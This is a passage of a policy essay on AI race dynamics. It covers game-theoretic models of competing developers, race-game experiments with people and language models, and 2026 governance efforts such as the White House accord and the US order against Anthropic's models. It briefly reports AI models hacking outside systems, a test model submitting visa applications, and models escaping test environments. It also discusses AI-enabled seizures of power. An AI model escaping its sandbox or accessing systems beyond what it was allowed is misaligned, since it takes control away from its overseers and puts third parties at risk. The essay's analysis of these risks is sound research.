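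Allies would have to rely on their ability to withhold supplies the host needs. The Netherlands can stop selling lithography machines, and South Korea can stop selling memory chips. That threat is strong before the project starts but weakens once the host has a large stock of chips that would keep working for years. Allies should therefore negotiate their safeguards before they help build the data centres. The draft treaty would also let members forbid training the AI to be loyal to one country or person. An AI that refused to help with a takeover could protect members better than a treaty, at least until the host retrained it.

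More partners also mean more ways for secrets to leak. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought this might be enough to rule out a multilateral project. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* offers a partial answer. The project would speed up helpful capabilities and hold back those that pose major risks, leaving less worth stealing.

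Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took a similar risk when they set up Urenco, a joint uranium enrichment company, in the early 1970s. It has plants in all three countries, and no government has ever seized the one on its territory. But A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

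## Does adding developers make the race more dangerous? Models and experiments

Limiting the number of AI projects makes more sense if competition makes developers careless. In the formula for the least careful developer, each developer has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, so adding developers raises the total risk only because more of them could fail. But rivals may also make each other hurry, which would raise each developer's own chance of failure. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this effect, and a few have tested how people or language models behave in simplified races.

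### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its carefulness, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a carefulness of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

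Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Being slightly less careful improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. When these two effects balance:

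P(disaster) = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

The probability of disaster is zero if μ is at least as large as e × n. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams have a 60% chance of disaster. Because the enmity e and the number of teams n appear only as a product, halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1, so sharing the benefits of AI to reduce enmity could partly replace limits on the number of developers.

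The danger changes when teams learn more about each other. These are the model's results for e = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When the teams know everyone's skill, the best team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it is. If it leads the second team by 0.3 and e is 1, it chooses a carefulness of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Adding teams makes close races more common, which increases the danger.

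Adding teams reduces the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Then only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The results on information weaken the case for having outsiders monitor developers, since publishing each one's progress might make developers hurry. But the teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't react to their rivals, an ability that matters a great deal in later models.

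### A lab that counts only its own losses

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business.

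Going slower can reduce the danger because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the danger. If a common rule sets one pace for all the labs to maximise their joint profits, it is worth waiting another month as long as:

V ≥ r

Here r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same profits a month later. A lab that is racing against N − 1 others will wait only if:

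V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The first term is N times as large because a lab that speeds up endangers all N labs but counts only its own possible loss. The second term comes from the contest, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. This term disappears under a common rule because some lab will win the prize at any shared pace.

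Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and κ at 0.075. With three labs and π = 0.5, a racing lab's threshold is:

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

So a racing lab will wait a month only if the delay improves safety 33 times as much as the common rule would require. That threshold rises with the number of labs, from 5.0% with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
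|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Labs can finish with 0.06% of their compute because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold in 69 months. The result therefore depends on companies continuing to buy chips very quickly while using almost none of them to build better AI. The version that allows only a year's delay seems easier to imagine, and it leaves a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe.

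Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. It falls to 4.1% if every lab also has to spend 25% of its compute on safety. When labs are racing, the same spending requirement lowers the chance only from 75% to 54%, partly because they also put more compute into capability research. Gan expects the same problem with the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

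### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their compute on capability research. The row for three racing labs therefore repeats the model's assumptions. The other rows are results of the model, but they would change if the assumptions did.

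If racing instead has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the common rule lowers this to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. These surveys don't assume a takeoff as fast as Gan's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 75% still seems very high.

Comparing remedies under the same assumptions is probably more useful than any single number. Going from three racing labs to two reduces the risk from 75% to 53%, while keeping three labs but making a head start half as decisive reduces it to 49%. If being early had no effect on who won the prize, the risk with three labs would be 12%. Weakening the rewards for being first, for instance by making it easier for customers to switch to a later model, might therefore reduce the risk more than removing a competitor.

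The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order in which two changes are made. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each lab count all the danger it adds closes only 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% when the assumed risk from racing is 25%.

### When more labs don't mean faster research

In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. This helps to isolate the effect on incentives, but it means that a new lab makes each of the others less dangerous, which is hard to believe. In another version, each lab brings the same amount of danger with it. The threshold for waiting a month then becomes:

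V ≥ 3 × r + 3 × κ × (1 − 1/N) × π

The 3s stay fixed because they come from Gan's three-lab baseline. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Each lab has slightly less reason to hurry with five labs than with three. It is less likely to win, so the prize matters less to it than the ordinary business it would lose in a catastrophe.

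Even so, total risk rises with each added lab, from one to five, because the danger it adds outweighs the extra caution. The claim that more labs add danger is therefore better supported than the claim that labs make each other race faster.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down a little. With N labs, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times the business that each lab would keep anyway. For two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. For three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and for five labs more than 15 times. A small slowdown is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs.

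Drastic restraint works somewhat better. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### What happens if everyone publishes

Gan also finds that if every lab published its research findings at once, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them.

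Ordinarily, a lab that does more research gets ahead. If it must share every finding immediately, all the labs advance together and none improves its odds of winning the prize. Its research still brings everyone's profits forward and puts everyone in danger. Each lab's share of the benefit therefore equals its share of the danger, so it makes the choice that the whole industry would make.

Scott Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral has the opposite moral, because openness lets the careless researcher set the pace. The two accounts differ mostly in their assumptions about who is racing. Gan's labs are identical, and each has a valuable business that a catastrophe would destroy, whereas Dr. Amoral ignores the danger and would have no reason to slow down. Dr. Good also wants a lead to allow time for testing, while Gan's labs want one only to win the prize.

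Real releases differ from Gan's ideal. Developers publish late, and each month of delay preserves part of their head start. By Gan's formula, a three-month delay would still improve a lab's odds against a rival by about 25%. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. The model also omits the fact that published findings reach foreign competitors.

Releasing a model's weights is also different from publishing the research behind it. Developers usually keep their training code private, so people who download a model often can't learn how it was trained. Gan's result therefore supports sharing research completely and immediately, but only weakly supports open-weight releases as companies make them now. It also doesn't account for misuse by the people who download the models.

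### When rivals can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate in the background. There is no danger until the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Such firms can hold back without a formal agreement. In the cautious outcome, a firm that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses until the research or its rival catches up. If both firms are level with safety research, they advance only as fast as the research does.

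Suppose that the two firms' profits grow at a rate m when both develop AI at full speed, that safety research advances at a fraction g of that speed, and that being ahead of it carries a constant risk λ. Both firms then expect to earn more by keeping pace with safety research if:

λ > (1 − g) × m

If m is 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firms do better if both hold back once the risk exceeds 5% a year. But they may still race. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only at high risk. These firms care about their profits and not about the public, so they might race at a level of risk that most people would find unacceptable.

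Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use it to reward restraint. Real developers compete for years and release new AI systems every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to reality on this point, and it supports letting outsiders see what developers have built.

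*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can stop development but never restart. A firm continues as long as the percentage increase in its future profits from further development exceeds the added risk of disaster. Suppose another month of development would raise a monopolist's profits by 1%, but a competing firm's by 3% because it would also take customers from its rival. The monopolist would stop once the risk reached 1% a month. Two competitors would stop somewhere between 1% and 3%, provided each could see immediately when the other stopped.

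The reasoning behind the upper limit extends to any number of firms, though the limit itself might move as firms joined. That reasoning depends on visibility and trust. Both firms may keep going until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be reckless and never stop. Faster detection can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

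Even with good monitoring, the number of developers could matter, partly because it affects how much they can trust one another. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of being reckless, a firm with one rival can be 95% confident that its rival isn't reckless. With nine rivals, its confidence that none of them is reckless falls to 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

Both of these models have only two firms, so they can't directly show whether a third would make the race more dangerous. They suit a race between countries better. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also treats the race as a contest between two main players, the United States and China.

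### Racing for a prize that isn't worth it

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, vary the number of firms while keeping their total resources fixed. Adding a firm therefore splits up the industry rather than bringing in new chips. Each firm decides how much to devote to speed and how much to safety. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in what they call doom.

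Above a certain number of firms, AGI becomes a bad bet for each of them, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose five firms have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, a catastrophe would cost each firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Each firm expects to get:

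0.6 × (1/5) × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = 12 − 80 = −68

If one firm leaves and this lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 38%, that firm's expected payoff is −76. So it stays in the race, although all five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

Giving every firm more computing power makes doom more likely above the same number of firms, but less likely below it, because the firms then devote enough of that power to safety. Restricting chips could therefore make doom more likely in an industry with few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve matters, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Adding a developer can thus make the race safer if the newcomer is unusually careful.

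*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion than Fudenberg and Koh, who find that a high enough risk stops the race. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy AGI as soon as they can, even though they expect to lose by it. The size of the danger doesn't affect their decision, because if a rival will go ahead anyway, waiting gives up the prize without avoiding the catastrophe. The difference between the two results probably depends on whether a competitor that holds back can get its rival to do the same.

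In the bleaker model, verification slows the race while AGI is still some way off, but makes it less stable in the last stage, when one side might suddenly break away. A well-designed law that makes developers liable for damage can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential.

### People and language models in a race game

Researchers have tested some of these ideas with a game derived from *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, players choose Safe and move forward one step, or choose Unsafe and move forward one and a half. Unsafe also brings a larger immediate reward. But a winner who has chosen Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which they chose it.

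Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play in pairs. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The maximum setback risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. At the 90% level, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything.

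People chose Unsafe about as often at the 60% level as at the 90% level, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played. Their opponent's behaviour mattered more. Other things equal, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker.

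Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test these last two effects, so both need confirming in another experiment. If they are real, one careless developer could make others careless too. The formula leaves this out because it assumes a fixed risk for each developer. But everyone played in pairs, so the experiment can't show what a third player would change.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. In two-player races, people chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. The rates for the seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven patterns of play and found all eleven among the people, but only a few in most models.

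They also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, all copies of one of two small OpenAI models:

| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. But Pham and colleagues caution that this is not a clean test of group size, because the rewards changed too. Under their payoff formula, each player earns 0.33 points a round when all three choose Safe, but loses 0.2 when all five do. The experiment also had no matching two-player races for comparison.

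The instructions mattered far more than the number of players. Changing the description of the company's head between very cautious and very bold changed GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points, while group size changed it by about three. Such models may also follow the game poorly. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next position correctly only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how AI agents would behave in a real race, and even weaker evidence of how companies would.

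In the older experiments on competing firms, volunteers became worse at holding back from competing as groups grew from two to four. Those experiments are better evidence on group size, although they concern prices and output rather than safety. In the AI race game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so neither kind of experiment shows how willing people are to endanger everyone else for a prize.

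### Seized power is missing from the models

None of these models counts an illegitimate seizure of power as a catastrophe:

| Model | Number of developers | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Varies | An accident with the winner's AI |
| Gan | Varies | Loss of control over AI |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Varies | Doom from unsafe AI |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two | A disaster that ends both firms' profits |
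| *Racing to Ruin* | Two | A collapse, such as extinction, that ends both firms' profits |
| *Strategic Preemption* | Competing firms or nations | A catastrophe that hits all of them |

Armstrong and colleagues come closest, because their teams can dislike a rival's victory as much as a disaster. But their formula for the probability of disaster leaves out the case where a rival builds an AI that works and uses it to rule the world. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. In Gan's model, the winner only collects a commercial prize. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses every human scientist, which is when its controller would be best placed to seize power.

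This omission affects the comparison between one developer and several. If N is 1, there is no contest, and Gan's condition for a racing lab becomes V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule. A monopolist would therefore take 69 months and have a 5.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as three independent labs that all obeyed the rule, even though the two situations are very different for anyone worried about AI-enabled coups.

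A model that counts only accidents or loss of control can't show that fewer developers are safer overall. Suppose a merger lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by A percentage points but raises the chance of a lasting seizure of power by S points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger makes the world safer only if A is larger than S. Someone who accepts Gan's 75% could tolerate a large S, because replacing three racing labs with one would lower the risk by about 69 points. But for someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5%, no merger can lower it by more than 5 points, so even a small S could cancel the benefit. None of the models estimates S.

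## What has restrained the leading developers so far

Gan's common rule lowers the danger because every lab has to obey it. No such rule exists, but companies and governments tried several weaker kinds of restraint in 2026. Six American companies signed a safety accord, 193 countries met in Geneva, and the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models and fought the company in court. The test of each attempt is whether it led a developer to delay, withhold or change a model, or to let in an inspector it would otherwise have kept out.

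### Six companies sign an accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to four layers of controls on frontier models:

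1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

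The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord "a start", while David Sacks praises the companies for "accepting responsibility". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law.

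Small numbers probably made the accord easier to reach. Six people signed a page of promises about two weeks after Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown. But the group was small partly because it included no Chinese developers, though China makes the best open-weight models, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon, which both own large amounts of AI compute.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

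| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

These deadlines were all in the future when the companies agreed to them, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them. They are also fairly easy to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have had safety teams for years, and although the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House's wording on the boards is even softer: the companies "will aim to have" a committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

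### Why noticing a problem isn't enough

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a safety promise, for example by releasing a model a month early. Let d be the chance that someone notices, a the chance that whoever notices does something about it, and L the resulting loss to the company. If the company cares only about money, it will keep the promise when:

d × a × L > G

If G is $1 billion, d is 50% and a is 10%, the loss has to exceed $20 billion. If whoever notices always acts, it only has to exceed $2 billion.

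The accord mainly raises d, because more people will be looking for problems. But people inside companies have noticed problems before. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor would have helped only if someone with authority over those executives had listened. The board committee is meant to have that authority, and it may be the most useful of the four layers. The auditors are in a weaker position, because the companies they work for can replace them with more agreeable ones the following year.

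The government has taken some steps that could raise a and L. Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026).

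The same officials are building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, so it is unclear what it would do to a company that ignored the warning.

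Prosecutors may have more power. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reported on 3 December that prosecutors will use new guidance to assess the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors usually consider such programmes when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, so a company that ignored its own auditor could be treated more harshly. But this applies only if the company has broken an existing law, and releasing a dangerous model too quickly may not be illegal.

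### Developers ask to be slowed down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. In September, Amodei published an essay with a three-part plan for regulation.

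His competitors Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major labs, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Policymakers were more divided, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

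Agreement among a few leaders does not appear to have been enough to slow development in the autumn. On 29 September OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored five points above the previous record on Epoch AI's capability index, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the average pace since 2024. Both companies had called for a slowdown, but neither held these products back. The products were presumably well under way before September, so the companies might still slow down later.

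Altman delayed selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This may relieve some pressure from investors, but it is different from delaying a model. Basu also noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and release their models. In the formula for the least careful developer, he wants to lower p, each developer's own risk, and assumes n will be fairly large. He opposes a general pause, but his proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. It would also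 require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

A company would want such a wait to apply to everyone because waiting 90 days alone could lose it most of its public lead. In early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, by Raschka's measure, and a leading company's closest rivals are much nearer than that. An American law would solve this problem between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but would not bind Chinese developers.

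### A promise that Anthropic took back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November cited that decision as one reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

People who favour a few coordinated developers can cite this case to show that promises have to be mutual, because a company that stops alone gives up its position and may not make the world any safer. People who want wider oversight can point out that the company was free to cancel its promise without the consent of anyone the promise was supposed to protect. Both points seem right. A joint promise by six companies would be more stable than a promise by one, but if the six could cancel it together, everyone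 else would be no better protected.

Sacks fears that the leading companies will write the law, and he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Karpf fears that the companies will police themselves without a law. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and he doesn't want its chief executive to decide how fast each competitor may go.

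Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. In its leaked share prospectus, it laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A general slowdown would also tend to preserve companies' current ranking, which benefits the leader.

But the plan doesn't look like a simple attempt to keep out competitors. The wait would apply to models much stronger than existing ones, so it would delay the leading developers first. Mandatory testing, however, would be relatively more expensive for start-ups. A fair version of the plan might exempt smaller developers until their models became dangerous, and would let people who don't work for the leading developers choose the tests.

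### What the Geneva meeting produced

The UN's Global Dialogue in July was much broader. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. They discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres proposed guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and a pledge on child safety, and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

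Tanner and colleagues don't report any government or company deciding to delay, inspect or change a model because of the Dialogue's Geneva meeting. Several participants in a July discussion under the Chatham House rule (which lets people report what was said but not who said it) still thought the meeting had gone fairly well. Some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract and the next steps unclear. The Dialogue's current mandate provides for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

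Five months is a short time in diplomacy. Governments founded the UN's climate panel in 1988 and took until 1992 to adopt a framework convention on climate change, which still contained no binding emissions cuts. The Geneva process could matter eventually by helping countries agree on facts. But frontier developers can release several generations of models in four years, so a process that slow would help little against a danger that arrives in 2027.

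The preparations for Geneva suggest that giving more governments a say would not automatically make AI policy more cautious. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This doesn't mean that governments oppose safety, and a country may need trained staff before it can check anything. But including more researchers and citizens' groups might do more for caution than including more governments.

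Some newer international bodies also give a large role to the companies that others might want to oversee. The AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July, has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. At its first meeting, it gave priority to connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthwhile goal that would also give these companies more customers.

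### Washington and Beijing build their own clubs

The United States sent a senior White House adviser to speak in Geneva rather than anyone of cabinet rank. She emphasised adoption, economic growth and AI that preserves liberty. Washington put more effort into Pax Silica, a group it leads for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Ten partners joined in June, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. The group's founding declaration is not binding and is mainly about supply chains.

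China sounded much more supportive of global rules. At a conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe were sceptical, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had taken part. They saw the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments, and thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

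Neither club gives its members a right to inspect the leading country's frontier models. Chinese developers have started to release some models in stages or keep them partly closed. Participants attributed this change to commercial pressure, although it looks like a form of restraint. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AGI.

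There was some hope of direct talks between the two powers, but in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bloomberg reported that in November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That leaves room for narrow agreements. Participants in the July discussion suggested one on responding to incidents with open-weight models and another on reporting AI risks to the financial system.

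### Why both powers resist binding verification

Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, thinks the structure of the AI industry makes binding agreements nearly impossible for now. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

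The argument about the United States is incomplete, because regulating at home doesn't restrain developers in China. An American government that seriously feared Chinese AI would have good reason to want an agreement with China, and some reason to accept limits in return. So the obstacle may be that Washington expects to win the race, or doubts that Beijing would keep its word, more than that it has nothing to gain.

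Inspectors can count chips or check that a data centre is idle without seeing the model weights. If network taps work, they would address much of the rest of China's objection. But a government that values secrecy might still object to having inspectors there, whatever equipment they brought.

Other countries could press the United States and China to do more, but Chatham House finds that they mostly want access. Developing countries rely on American or Chinese technology, and middle powers worry about being cut off. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held back Fable 5 in June, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. A country worried about losing access is unlikely to demand a tougher inspection of the next model.

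Regulators also have very little money compared with the industry. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it promised the institute £100 million over two years. At the estimated 2026 rate, the cloud companies would spend that much in a little over two hours. Regulators need enough computing power to run serious tests and enough money to keep staff whom the companies would like to hire, though they don't need to match the companies' spending.

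Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing harms governments more than cooperating would. The months before the White House accord partly fit this prediction. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments, and the accord mentions models that access systems in unintended ways. But those incidents led only to a voluntary pact within one country. A crisis bad enough to produce an international treaty might be the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

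### When the US government blocked two models

The clearest case of outside restraint was the US government's June order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which made the company withdraw and change its best products. Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security before they came back, according to Fortune (2026). No meeting of companies or countries achieved anything comparable that year.

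This depended on the government's existing legal powers and on the company being in its territory. It would have been harder if fifty countries had hosted equally good developers. People who favour concentration can reasonably count the episode as evidence for their view, at least if they trust that government.

Trust is difficult because outsiders can see little. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the centre's new director replaced someone who was reportedly pushed out after four days. So the centre's evaluators need the companies' cooperation, and their jobs depend on the administration.

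On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing and put the Treasury and security agencies in the lead. Tanner and colleagues couldn't tell whether these agencies' access would connect with the centre's evaluations. Ten days later the government nonetheless blocked Anthropic's models. In August the White House reviewed a testing framework with several companies and declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the most important technology in the world.

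The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the June order prevented much harm. Anthropic says the weakness that prompted the order was minor. If that is right, the government imposed a large burden for a small gain in safety. An independent inspector with access to both the model and the government's evidence could have settled the question, and foreign governments that lost access had strong reason to want the answer.

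### The Pentagon and Anthropic

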